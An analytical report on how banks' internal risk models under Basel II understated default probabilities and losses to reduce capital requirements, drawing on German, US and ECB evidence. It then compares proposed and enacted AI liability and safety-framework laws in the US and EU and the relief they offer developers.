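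The total is also much larger than the comparison of single firms would suggest. A PD that is 22 to 29% too low produces a capital shortfall of 12.5 to 17.5% at the median, far below 76%. The comparison of firms isolates the effect of having capital at stake, because it measures how far a PD used to set capital fell below another bank's PD for the same borrower. The €34.7 billion measures how far PDs fell below actual defaults, whatever the reason.

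### Where a low estimate paid most

If capital relief caused the low PDs, they should have been lowest where they saved banks the most capital. Behn and colleagues tested this in several ways. Most of the tests use only loans that had already moved to IRB, so the order in which loans moved cannot affect those results.

- Safe borrowers. Among firms with below-median PDs, the PDs that counted were about 30% lower than those that did not. Among firms above the median, the gap was about 12%.
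- Banks short of capital. Among IRB loans to the same firm in the same year, a bank's PD was about 2% lower for each percentage point less capital it had. A bank with a capital ratio of 10% would report a PD roughly a tenth below that of a bank at 15%. At the banks with the most capital, above 16.7%, PDs were slightly higher than the defaults that followed.
- Banks that live on lending. Banks that earned more of their income from fees and trading, and so had less to gain from cheaper loans, reported higher PDs for the same firm.
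- Large banks. They reported higher PDs than smaller IRB banks did. Theory gave no clear prediction here, since a large bank has more staff to work on its models but also has other ways to cut its requirement.

The theory of under-reporting predicts the capital result more clearly than the others. But that result comes from comparing different banks, so it cannot rule out the rival explanation Plosser and Santos raised, that some banks are more cautious than others.

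Advanced IRB, which gives banks more freedom than foundation IRB, had lower risk weights and higher loan losses, and so a wider gap between required capital and actual losses. But from 2010 to 2012, PDs were further below actual defaults under foundation IRB. Behn and colleagues suggested that a bank with a choice would rather understate the LGD than the PD, because the LGD is harder to check against outcomes. That seems plausible, but the evidence consists of averages, because there were too few overlapping loans for a full regression.

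### Old borrowers and new ones

Banks do not seem to have saved capital in the crudest way, by lowering a borrower's PD on the day the portfolio moved to IRB. In 7,685 observations of lending relationships that began under the standardised approach and switched to IRB, Behn and colleagues found no significant change in the PD. The estimates that follow each relationship over time rule out a drop of much more than a tenth, so banks are unlikely to have lowered old customers' PDs by 22 to 29%.

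The gap came mostly from newer lending. The researchers compared banks' PDs with actual defaults in 2009 and 2010 for IRB loans from the year before the reform and the year after it. Defaults exceeded forecasts by more for the later loans than for the earlier ones, with a difference of 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Loans still under the standardised approach showed no such difference, but that control is noisy and could rule out an effect of the same size only for 2010.

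Understated risk is easier to hide in new loans than in old ones, which could explain why only new loans carry the bias. A bank cannot change an approved model without permission, but some of the model's inputs are matters of judgement, such as the quality of a company's management. A loan officer who has doubts about a new customer can leave them out of the rating, and the bank has no earlier PD for that customer that would make the new one look odd. Lowering the PDs of hundreds of existing customers in the same month would be visible to any supervisor.

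The same pattern could arise without any bank deliberately understating risk, through what the study calls a winner's curse. Suppose five banks assess a company and each makes an honest error. The bank with the lowest PD needs the least capital, can offer the lowest interest rate and wins the business, so only its PD enters the register. Each bank may be right on average about the companies it assesses and still too optimistic about those that become its customers. IRB makes this worse by tying capital, and therefore the price of the loan, to the PD. The effect would be more bias in new loans and none in old ones.

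### What the interest rates reveal

Interest rates can help separate these two explanations, because a bank that won a customer through honest optimism should charge that customer less. Behn and colleagues found that rates were higher on loans that had moved to IRB, averaging 8.8%, compared with 7.9% on loans that were waiting to move. For the same firm in the same year, the rate was 1 to 2 percentage points higher on the loan that had moved. They concluded that the banks knew about the risk and did not report it.

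This is the study's main evidence about what banks knew, and it is weaker than the rest. The register doesn't record interest rates, so the researchers worked them out from repayment schedules and each firm's total interest bill. The comparison within firms uses 1,677 observations.

The gap in interest rates also looks too big for understated PDs alone to explain. A firm has only one true PD in a given year, so its two lenders can charge different rates because they hold different beliefs or because the loans have different terms. If the average reported PD of 1.8% were a quarter too low, the true PD would be about 2.4%, and at an LGD of 45% the extra expected loss would be roughly 0.3% of the loan a year. Even adding a generous risk premium would probably not bring this to 2 percentage points. Maturity, the ranking of the debt or a bank's hold over its customer must account for some of the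 difference, and the controls only partly cover these factors.

Loss rates give some independent evidence that the loans with lower risk weights were at least as risky, so lenders had some reason to charge more for them. Banks' loan-by-loan write-offs were about the same in the two groups, at around half a per cent. After banks' later portfolio-wide corrections, loss rates were 0.64 to 0.78 percentage points higher on the IRB portfolios.

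Behn and colleagues argue that banks used the discretion the rules gave them, and do not claim fraud. The evidence supports their interpretation better than it supports a conscious lie. The within-firm result shows that PDs were lower when capital was at stake, but not whether someone at the bank chose a low number or whether many people, over several years, each found the convenient assumption slightly more convincing. The interest rates tend to support the first explanation, and the absence of any drop in existing PDs tends to support the second.

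Supervisors were badly placed to notice either, because they did not see the interest rates and examined models one at a time, each with far fewer loans than the researchers had in total. Chance is a much more plausible explanation for a discrepancy in one model than for a discrepancy across 45 banks together.

### The effect on lending

Lower capital requirements also shifted lending toward the banks that received them. Behn and colleagues found that banks that adopted IRB increased their lending by about 9% relative to other German banks around the reform. Within the IRB banks, loans in portfolios that had moved to IRB grew about 8% more than loans in portfolios that had not. Growth was strongest for firms with low PDs.

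Feess and Hege's model predicted that banks with rating systems would grow and choose safer loans, if safe lending paid well enough. The banks did grow, but their loans were safer only by the banks' own ratings. The firms with low reported PDs were the ones whose risk the banks had understated most, and loans under IRB defaulted at least as often as the others. The study did not weigh borrowers' gain from extra credit against the lower capital backing it, and it leaves open the possibility that tying capital to individual risk may have improved the allocation of loans even with the bias.

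### One US loan, several banks

The American evidence comes from syndicated loans. US regulators collect data on every such loan of $20 million or more that several supervised institutions hold, and since 2009 the banks adopting Basel II have had to report their own PD, LGD and EAD for these loans every quarter. In a 2014 staff report, Plosser and Santos used these records for 2010 to 2013, with estimates from fifteen very large banks on 14,870 loans to 7,569 borrowers.

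For each loan, they found the median of the PDs that banks reported and measured how far each bank was from it. Because the PDs are for the same loan on the same date, the state of the economy can't explain the differences. One bank's PDs averaged 25% below the median and another's 69% above it. Only three of the fifteen banks were below the median on average.

They then related the differences to each bank's Tier 1 capital ratio. For each percentage point lower the ratio was, a bank's PDs were 0.07 percentage points lower. On a loan with the sample's median PD of 0.7%, that would lower the capital requirement by about 4%. Across whole portfolios, the gap in PD between banks with low and high capital was about 1 percentage point. They estimated the effect on risk-weighted assets at as much as 33%, though their conclusion gives 30%.

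The 33% figure is better read as the upper limit, for a bank at the bottom of the range with fairly risky loans. In the worked example's formula, lowering a PD by a full point, from 1.5% to 0.5%, cuts the capital requirement by a third. More than half of the loans in the sample already had a PD below 1%, so no bank could lower those PDs by a full point.

Some of the banks were also still in a trial period, calculating their capital requirement under the new rules while the old ones applied. A low PD did not yet reduce those banks' requirement, so their incentive to report one was less direct than in Germany. A temporary floor makes the incentive less direct in the same way.

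### Caution or a shortage of capital

Plosser and Santos had several ways to test whether the low PDs came from a shortage of capital or from a relaxed attitude to risk.

They compared each bank with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference in attitude between banks. When a bank's capital fell, its PDs fell relative to those of the other banks in the same loans. If the PDs were driving the capital ratio, the banks with low PDs would have looked well capitalised, because on its own a lower PD reduces risk-weighted assets and so raises the ratio.

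The link with capital was also stronger for loans that made up a larger part of the bank's portfolio, where a low PD was worth more, and for loans to private companies, where it was harder to challenge. The link could also have arisen because banks short of capital only joined syndicates whose borrowers they happened to like. To check this, the researchers looked separately at lead banks just after the loan began, since lead banks arrange the loan and have other reasons to hold part of it. The link was at least as strong for them.

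Interest rates again provided a check. At banks with less capital, rates rose more with each point of reported PD, as they would if the reported PDs were too low. Reported PDs also explained less of the variation in these banks' rates, which suggests that the banks set prices using information they left out of their risk estimates. A greater tolerance for risk would not obviously weaken the link between PDs and rates. But only eight banks had enough loans for the calculation, so the evidence for a relationship with capital is weak.

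The study has no data on defaults and measures each bank against the others, so it could not have detected whether all fifteen were too optimistic or all too cautious. This makes it a good complement to the German study, which could compare PDs with what happened to the borrowers but provided less evidence on how each bank changed over time.

The journal version, *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), keeps the main findings. Banks with less capital report lower risk, the pattern holds when each bank is compared with itself, and it is stronger for large, risky and opaque loans. The journal version concludes more firmly that banks under-report risk in response to capital constraints, whereas the staff report left more room for differences in attitude as an explanation. The figures of 0.07 points, 1 point and 33% come from the staff report, which the Federal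 Reserve Bank of New York issued as preliminary work.

### Safe loans or risky ones

The two studies' results seem to conflict. Banks understated risk most on safe loans in Germany and on risky loans in the United States. Each result matches what its researchers had expected from the shape of the IRB curve, as described in the theory section.

The German and American studies disagree partly because they use different units. The German regressions measure the gap in proportion to the PD, and the American ones measure it in percentage points. Suppose a bank understates a safe firm's PD of 0.1% by 30% and a risky firm's PD of 5% by 12%. The understatement is proportionally larger for the safe firm, but in percentage points it is larger for the risky one, at 0.6 compared with 0.03. The same bank could therefore produce opposite findings in the two studies. The two patterns may still differ, but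 the contrast is weak evidence of any real difference between German and American banks.

### Disagreement over the loss given default

*Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) found more mixed results when it compared the PDs and LGDs that nine large US banks assigned to the same syndicated loans. The PDs for a given loan varied a lot, but only a few banks were systematically above or below the median bank. Random disagreement largely cancels out over a portfolio, so the PD results are fairly reassuring about most of the banks. But many banks' LGDs did differ systematically, by enough to change their minimum capital significantly.

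Plosser and Santos also found large differences in LGD. Bank averages ranged from about 5 points below the median to about 5 points above it, on loans with an average LGD of 34%. Since capital is proportional to LGD, a bank at the top of that range would need about a third more capital than one at the bottom for the same loan and PD.

They found no link between a bank's reported LGDs and its capital ratio, although banks short of capital reported lower PDs. They thought PDs might be easier to understate, because a default model draws on a wider choice of data and because a cut from 1.5% to 0.5% looks less dramatic than the equivalent cut in LGD, from 36% to 12%. The German researchers had argued that LGDs would be easier to understate. Neither group has direct evidence on how bank staff chose between the two.

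Differences in LGD are also weaker evidence against a bank, because one lender may be better than another at recovering its money after a default. Unless the estimates can be compared with actual recoveries, a low LGD could reflect skill, optimism or poor data on past recessions. These studies therefore provide the least evidence about LGD, the parameter with the most direct effect on capital.

### When the supervisor changed

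The German and American studies cover no years after 2013. In November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of about 130 of the largest banks in the euro area, generally those with more than €30 billion of assets, from national supervisors. The capital rules stayed the same for everyone, so the switch offers a rare test of whether it matters who supervises the banks.

Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022), in *Supranational Supervision*, again used the German credit register to compare loans to the same firm, this time between IRB banks that moved to ECB supervision and IRB banks that stayed under the national supervisor. After the change, the banks under the ECB raised their PDs by 4.1% and their risk weights by about 7 percentage points relative to the others. Losses on the loans did not change, so the loans had not become riskier.

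Before the change, the larger banks had reported risk weights 8.2 points lower than smaller banks for the same firm, while suffering loss rates 0.6 points higher. Afterwards the difference in risk weights disappeared. Banks whose new supervisory teams had fewer German members reported higher risk weights and probabilities of default than similar banks whose teams had more. The researchers attribute these results to national supervisors' earlier leniency towards large banks. They did not find the same leniency towards banks with heavy losses, which they might have found if the supervisors had been trying to protect weak banks or the local economy.

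This is good evidence for the part of the theory that depends on detection, since only the supervisor changed and the reward for a low estimate stayed the same. If large IRB banks understated PDs less than smaller ones, as the earlier finding indicates, but still had lower risk weights for the same firm, the difference may have come through LGD or the treatment of collateral. The two studies cover different years and define size differently, so this is only a guess.

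Stricter supervision raised the estimates but did not clearly improve them. For safer loans, models at banks under the ECB became worse at telling future defaulters from other borrowers, while models at banks under the national supervisor improved. The spread of PDs at the large banks shrank by 6%. Haselmann and colleagues took this as a sign that a distant supervisor knows less about the banks it checks. A supervisor who distrusts low estimates can push them all up, including some that were correct.

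The banks supervised by the ECB also cut their lending to a given firm by about 10% relative to the other banks. They cut lending most to risky firms, which then borrowed from smaller banks. Firms that had relied on the large banks lost sales and jobs. Some of that lending had depended on understated risk, and it is not obvious that the economy is safer when smaller banks with less sophisticated risk management hold the same loans.

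The study also covers the rest of the euro area, but uses totals for each bank instead of individual loans. Risk-weighted assets as a share of total assets rose by about 3.2 percentage points at large banks whose supervisors came mostly from abroad, relative to smaller banks with more local teams. The figure was similar in the countries hit hardest by the sovereign debt crisis, such as Greece and Spain. Because bank totals can't be used to compare ratings of the same borrower, the increase could partly reflect changes in what the banks lent as well as in how they rated it.

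## What supervisors found when they re-tested banks' models

Supervisors have re-tested banks' estimates on a large scale in two ways. They have asked many banks to rate the same borrowers and looked for outliers, and they have sent inspectors into banks to examine how their models work. The inspections produced the more worrying results.

### Thirty-two banks and one list of borrowers

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) gave 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions a list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 large companies. Each bank supplied its PD as of June 2012 for every listed borrower to which it had an exposure. Banks on advanced IRB also supplied an LGD, usually for an ordinary unsecured claim. Unlike the similar comparison in QIS-4, this exercise collected the estimates that banks used to calculate their risk-weighted assets.

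The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky they were, especially about the banks' losses in a default. For many governments, the middle half of the banks' estimates of loss given default (LGD) spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. Setting every bank's LGD to the median for each borrower would have cut the spread in risk weights by about 70% for governments and about a third for companies. Doing the same with probabilities of default (PDs) would have narrowed the spread less in both cases.

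To estimate the effect on capital, the Committee then assumed that every bank had capital equal to 10% of its risk-weighted assets, and recalculated the ratio using the median risk weights for lending to governments, banks and companies. The ratio stayed within one percentage point of 10% at 22 of the 32 banks. It fell to 7.8% at the most optimistic bank and rose to 11.8% at the most cautious. If the most optimistic bank had €10 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, the median risk weights would raise those assets to about €128 billion.

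Only two banks would have lost more than a point, so eight must have gained more than a point. The outliers were more often cautious than optimistic relative to the median.

These estimates of the effect on capital are rough. The companies on the list made up less than 10% of the average participant's corporate exposures, and the Committee assumed that each bank's other corporate exposures deviated by the same amount. It also made no adjustment for household lending, although mortgages had contributed most to the fall in capital that the impact studies projected.

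### How much of the variation was real

The Committee also examined a wider group of about 100 banks. Among the 67 with comparable data, the average risk weight for credit ranged from 11% to 62%. The Committee attributed up to three quarters of the variation to real differences in the banks' assets.

To separate these differences, the Committee gave every bank the industry's average risk weight for each type of asset, so that only the mix of assets could vary. The mix accounted for about half of the variation. The other half came from differences within each type of asset, which the Committee tentatively attributed about equally to real differences in risk and to differences in banks' practices. This suggests that real differences in risk explain about three quarters of the variation, though the quarter from within asset types is a much less certain estimate than the half from the mix.

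The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes common rules for banks, reached a less reassuring figure. According to GlobalCapital's *Bank models create half of all RWA variation, says EBA*, it found that differences in balance sheets and regulation left half of the variation unexplained. The two results may be closer than they look, because both the EBA and the Committee attributed about half of the variation to things an outsider can observe, but the Committee also attributed part of the rest to real risk.

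Neither figure measures how accurate the estimates were. The industry averages in the Basel Committee calculation came largely from the banks' own models, so an error that all the banks shared would have skewed the averages too. The Committee acknowledged that nobody knew the true level of risk, and that two banks could report identical figures that both came from faulty estimates.

Supervisors visited 12 of the 32 banks to find out why their estimates differed. Two banks had used data that left out the recent financial crisis. Many had few defaults by large companies on record, and some could not separate them from defaults by small firms. When banks used judgement to fill gaps in the data, they raised some estimates and lowered others. Honest error would produce this pattern, which is some evidence against the idea that banks were generally trying to save capital. But the Committee did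 not examine whether the banks with low estimates were short of capital, as Plosser and Santos did for US banks.

### Europe's yearly comparison

EU law requires supervisors to compare banks' models every year. The latest report, EBA (2026), covers 99 institutions and uses data from the end of 2024.

PDs have moved closer together for several types of lending. For loans to companies, the EBA followed 40 banks from 2015 to 2025 and found that the range covering nearly all their average PDs had shrunk from 3.5 to 2.5 percentage points. The range for the middle half of the banks barely changed, so the narrowing came from banks at the extremes. LGDs show no clear trend.

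The EBA then checked whether real risk explained the remaining differences. Banks whose borrowers had defaulted more often over ten years reported higher PDs on average, but their PDs overlapped heavily with those of other banks. For loans to companies, the ratio of lending to collateral explained only 15% of the variation in LGD. Even among banks that had lent less than 2.5 times the value of their collateral, average LGDs ranged from about 10% to 40%, so required capital could differ fourfold at the same PD. Some of this variation may reflect national insolvency law, since creditors recover more in some countries than in others.

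Two other comparisons make the current PDs look more cautious than the German ones from 2008 to 2012:

- On average, PDs were above the ten-year default rate for every type of lending the EBA checked. But the ten years to 2024 leave out the financial crisis, so they are a fairly easy test.
- Banks also estimate PDs for their accounts, to decide how much to set aside for bad loans. For company loans under advanced IRB, the median bank's accounting PD was 81% of its regulatory one. If banks were telling supervisors a convenient story, one might expect the regulatory PD to be lower. However, the regulatory figure includes compulsory margins for error, and a low accounting PD also benefits a bank because it raises reported profit. At about a quarter of banks the accounting PD was the higher of the two.

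National supervisors gave the EBA their own assessments of 87 institutions. They considered almost half of the estimates adequate. In several portfolios they judged 10 to 13% of the estimates to be unjustifiably low, but they rarely judged more than 5% to be unjustifiably high. The errors therefore mostly reduced required capital, as the theory of under-reporting predicts. This evidence is only suggestive, because supervisors are legally required to correct underestimates in particular and so probably look harder for them.

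### Two hundred inspections

When the ECB became a bank supervisor, it inherited models that different national supervisors had approved. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes the project it began in 2016 to check them. Inspectors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, covering models for credit risk, trading losses and the risk that a trading partner defaults. There were too many credit models to inspect them all, so the ECB used the EBA's comparisons to help choose those that covered the most lending or seemed to perform worst.

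The inspectors recorded more than 5,800 deficiencies, about 30% of them serious. Of the investigations into models for households and small companies, 67% found at least one serious problem with the PD, and 95% of those that reviewed the LGD found at least one with that estimate. Of the investigations into models for large companies, banks and specialised lending, where defaults are rare, 96% found a serious problem with these estimates. The ECB nevertheless concluded that banks could keep using their models, subject to corrections.

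Many of the faults were ordinary choices of method. The ECB illustrates two with invented figures.

Inspectors found several banks calculating their average default rate by dividing all defaults by all borrowers, although the rules require them to average the yearly rates. For example, a bank might grow from 500 borrowers to 2,400 over seven years while its yearly default rate falls from 5% to 2.3%. Averaging the seven yearly rates gives 3.1%, but dividing all defaults by all borrowers gives 2.7%, because the good later years have more borrowers. For the company loan in the worked example, using 2.7% instead of 3.1% would lower required capital by about 3%.

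The choice of years can matter much more. In the other illustration, the average default rate is 1.6% over 2005–2017 but 0.8% over 2013–2017. A bank that used only the last five years would meet the minimum length of data but leave out the crisis. Its capital requirement for the same loan would be about a fifth lower than if it used the full period.

The ECB issued, or was preparing to issue, 253 decisions, and 74% of them limited the use of a model, for example by imposing a minimum loss given default (LGD) until the bank fixed the problem. The ECB estimated that these limits and the model changes it approved would together raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the inspected models by 12%, or about €275 billion. At the 8% minimum capital requirement, that is €22 billion more in required capital. The average bank's ratio of common equity, the strongest form of capital, to risk-weighted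 assets fell by 0.71 percentage points, and the median bank's fell by 0.51.

### Why the two tests can disagree

In the common-borrower test, the estimates fell on both sides of the benchmark, while the inspections raised requirements by a large amount overall. The results differed partly because the benchmark was the banks' own median. About as many estimates always fall above a median as below it, so the test could not show whether banks were too optimistic as a group. Inspectors compare each model with the rules, so they can find every bank's model deficient.

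The table shows what each test would find if a borrower's true PD were 1%.

| What the banks report | Common-borrower test | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| One bank 0.5%, the others 1% | Flags the low bank | Finds the fault if the bank's method breaks a rule |
| One bank 1%, the others 0.5% | Flags the accurate bank as too high | Can find the fault at the others |
| All 0.5%, because all left out the bad years | Finds nothing | Finds the fault if inspectors insist on including bad years |
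| All 0.5%, using a method that the rules accept | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |

The second row also creates an incentive problem. If supervisors publish the median, a cautious bank learns that it could report lower risk without attracting attention. The Basel Committee considered publishing benchmarks and warned that banks might treat them as a "safe harbour", so that estimates would converge while overall capital fell. The narrower range of PDs in Europe is therefore an improvement only if the banks converged on the right level.

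Inspections have a different weakness, in that the inspector's standard may be partly a convention. When a bank recovers money years after a default, it has to discount the payments to work out its loss. In another ECB illustration, the same recoveries produce an LGD of 66.7% at a discount rate of 2% and 69.5% at the 5.5% in the EBA's guidelines. Using the higher rate raises required capital by about 4%. The guidelines were not yet binding, so the ECB only recommended that banks bear them in mind.

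A stricter standard does not always produce better estimates, as Haselmann and colleagues found for safer loans under the ECB. Corrections can also make banks' estimates more alike without making them more accurate. When the ECB simulated the effect of its limits on LGDs for large companies and banks, the spread between banks shrank considerably, partly because the limits gave many banks the same minimum.

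If all the banks make the same error and the rules allow it, only a comparison with later defaults and losses, like the one in the German study, can reveal it. Governments and large banks may never default often enough for such a comparison.

### How much of the relief rested on weak models

The 12% increase gives a rough idea of how much capital relief came from estimates that did not meet the rules. Suppose a bank needs €10 billion of capital under the standardised approach. If IRB lowers this by 13.3%, the average for large banks moving to foundation IRB in QIS 5, the bank needs €8.67 billion. A 12% correction raises that to €9.71 billion and removes more than three quarters of the relief. If IRB lowers the requirement by 27.5%, the most the permanent international floor will allow, the same correction removes about a third of the relief.

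So weak modelling may have accounted for a substantial part of the relief, though probably not all of it. Several things make the share uncertain:

- The ECB chose credit models partly because they seemed to perform badly, so the models it did not inspect may need smaller corrections.
- The total includes models for trading risks, which have nothing to do with IRB.
- Some limits were stopgaps for missing data, and a cautious minimum may exceed the true risk.
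- An error that the rules permit would not appear in the total at all.

The corrections have also been slow. European banks were supposed to finish most of them by January 2022, but the EBA reports that some banks were still using partly non-compliant models in September 2025, and that supervisors expected a few portfolios to comply only during 2026.

### What a correction says about intent

Reuters' *ECB finds top euro zone banks underreport risk* (2021) described the €275 billion as under-reporting. The ECB's press release said the banks "held more risks than they previously estimated", which is closer to what inspectors can establish. An inspector can show that a method breaks a rule and lowers the estimate, but usually not why the bank chose it.

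The wrongly averaged default rate could have been an honest mistake. Dividing all defaults by all borrowers is a natural calculation, and the result was too low only because the bank grew while defaults were falling. If it had grown as a recession began, the same method would have made its PD too high. But an analyst could also have tried both methods and kept the result that required less capital.

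The ECB also attributed some deficiencies to a lack of guidance or to national authorities' different interpretations of the rules. A bank that followed its own supervisor's reading might have held too little capital for years without hiding anything. The missing capital is still a problem for the public, but it calls for clearer rules more than for punishment.

Evidence of motive would have to come from how the faults varied across banks. The ECB's total combines the corrections at all 65 banks, so it cannot be used to compare banks that needed the capital saving with those that did not.

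## What relief AI laws and bills offer for a safety framework

Banks had been receiving capital relief under Basel II for years by the time economists studied it. Most of the relief proposed for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, still exists only in bills. As of December 2026, no American measure covered here that is in force gives developers protection from lawsuits in return for adopting a safety framework. The European Union gives developers that sign its code of practice an easier way to show that they comply with its rules. California will let courts treat a voluntary audit as evidence once the state has settled the audit standards.

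The bills offer two kinds of relief. Protection from liability would stop people harmed by a model from suing its developer, or would make them prove serious misconduct first. Under pre-emption, a federal law would override state laws, so a developer would have fewer sets of rules to follow.

### Where each measure stands

Illinois SB 3444 offers the most relief. Under the bill, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer would not be liable for the worst harms its model caused if the developer did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill on 4 February 2026. Its official record, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), shows that it went to committee the same day. There is no sign that it has passed, and it will lapse when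 the current General Assembly ends in January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois lawmakers did pass another frontier safety bill in 2026. That bill, SB 315, requires audits.

The RISE Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2081*, 2025) would protect a developer if its product makes an error while a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the bill in June 2025. Congress has not passed it, and it will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

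Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would require developers to publish safety frameworks and submit to audits. It would not protect them from liability, but it would stop states from imposing new duties on them in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not yet published the full text. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) relayed a report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may go ahead without Obernolte.

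California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, says it takes effect on 1 January. The law creates a system of independent verification organisations, auditors that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. The state agency in charge has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for choosing them.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is already in use. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that signs the code can rely on it to show that it meets its legal duties, until the EU adopts formal standards. A developer that does not sign has the same duties and must show compliance another way. The European Commission must also take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

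| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Relief for the developer | Who approves the framework | Does the relief grow as reported risk falls? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Introduced, not in force | Immunity for critical harms, unless intentional or reckless | Nobody | Mostly no, but a model judged much like an earlier one needs no new report |
| RISE Act | Pending until 3 January 2027 | Immunity for errors in professional use | Nobody | No |
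| FRONTIER Act, July text | Pending until 3 January 2027; Trahan is rewriting it | Fewer state duties, no immunity | Licensed verifiers, for the largest developers | No, because duties depend on size |
| California SB 813 | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | An audit counts as evidence in court | A recognised auditor, if the developer hires one | No |
| EU code of practice | In use | Easier proof of compliance | The Commission approved the code and supervises its use | Only if the Commission accepts that a model poses no systemic risk |

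### How much the relief is worth

SB 3444 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or more than $100 million of computing. It defines a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an act that the model committed without meaningful human intervention and that would be a crime if a person did it.

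Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance each year of causing a critical harm that costs $2 billion, and a court would hold the developer liable in half of such cases. Its expected liability is $10 million a year. If a fifth of those judgments would rest on recklessness, which the immunity doesn't cover, the immunity saves the developer $8 million a year. At a 5% chance of harm, it would save $40 million. The immunity is therefore worth most to the developer with the most dangerous model, whatever that developer has reported, whereas the saving under Basel II went to the banks that reported the least risk.

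The definition also means that a developer could owe less for causing more damage. A developer whose carelessness led to $900 million of damage could be liable for all of it. If the damage came to $1.1 billion, it would owe nothing, as long as it had published its documents and a court did not find it reckless. Recklessness usually means going ahead despite knowing of a serious risk, so victims of ordinary carelessness in the second case would have no claim.

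The RISE Act concerns everyday mistakes. If a doctor relied on an AI product that suggested the wrong dose, the patient could not sue the developer for the error but could still sue the doctor. Each claim would be far smaller than one for a catastrophe, but such errors are much more common, so the RISE Act could be worth more to a typical developer than SB 3444. The Act would not protect a developer that had been reckless or had knowingly misrepresented its product.

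Pre-emption is harder to value, because a developer would exchange state duties for federal ones. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, according to Trahan's office, the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The largest developers would probably have more to do under the FRONTIER Act than under a state law that only requires them to publish a framework. The July text would also protect companies whose models are too small to fall under the federal duties, because its limit on states covers anyone who builds an AI model. But many state bills have the same 10^26 threshold as the federal one, so this protection mostly matters for future laws aimed at smaller models. A developer would get pre-emption without adopting a framework, so pre-emption would do little to reward a good one.

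Under the California law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that met the state's standards would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. In the example above, an audit that cut the developer's chance of losing from 50% to 40% would save the developer $2 million a year.

An earlier version of SB 813 offered developers more relief. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, a summary of the bill, private bodies would have certified AI systems, and a legal presumption might have protected the developers of certified models in civil suits. Lawmakers removed the presumption, leaving only the audit's status as evidence. Relief in the federal bill shrank too. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered the June draft, and Capitol Releases, which carries Trahan's press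 statements, reports that the sponsors narrowed the pre-emption after seven weeks of comments. The November outline narrows it further. Relief grew during the Basel II negotiations, but the Basel Committee had promised it to banks beforehand, while American lawmakers had promised AI developers none.

### Who checks the framework

Banks needed a supervisor's approval for their models, and ECB inspectors still found thousands of deficiencies in them. SB 3444 has no approval step. A developer would write its protocol, publish it on its website and follow it before releasing the model. Nobody would check the protocol's quality until someone sued over a catastrophe.

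The content requirements are loose. The protocol need only include a high-level summary of the developer's tests, the thresholds it uses to identify a critical risk, and "an illustrative summary of the potential actions the developer may take" if a model reaches one. It must explain whether and how the developer will use outside assessors, so a developer could comply by saying it will use none. The developer could also redact trade secrets.

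A developer could instead sign the EU code, or reach an agreement that lets a federal agency test its models and release information about those already on the market. Either step would count as compliance if the developer also had a similar protocol of its own. On a literal reading, the bill would then treat the developer as having followed its protocol even if it had not. The bill expressly forbids false statements only in the certificate that a developer files with the state about its federal agreement.

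The RISE Act also lacks an approval step, but it would set a standard for the model card, the document in which a developer describes how it tested its product and where the product falls short. The card would have to describe both "as rigorously as or more rigorously than industry peers". This standard has the same weakness as supervisors' comparisons of banks with the banks' own median. If every developer published an equally thin card, they would all meet it.

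The FRONTIER Act goes much further. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years would have to hire an outside auditor each year to check that it followed its own framework. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework was adequate. In outline, this would work as follows:

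1. The verifier reports at least every six months, and sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot hold back a bad one.
2. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond to the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the response is enough.
3. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can order the developer to suspend or restrict the model, with a penalty of up to $10 million a day for disobeying.

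The July text appears to require a developer only to explain its response to a recommendation. It contains no general duty to follow recommendations, although later regulations might add one.

The verifier judges whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer would therefore gain as much by overstating the benefits as by understating the risk, and the benefits are harder for an outsider to dispute.

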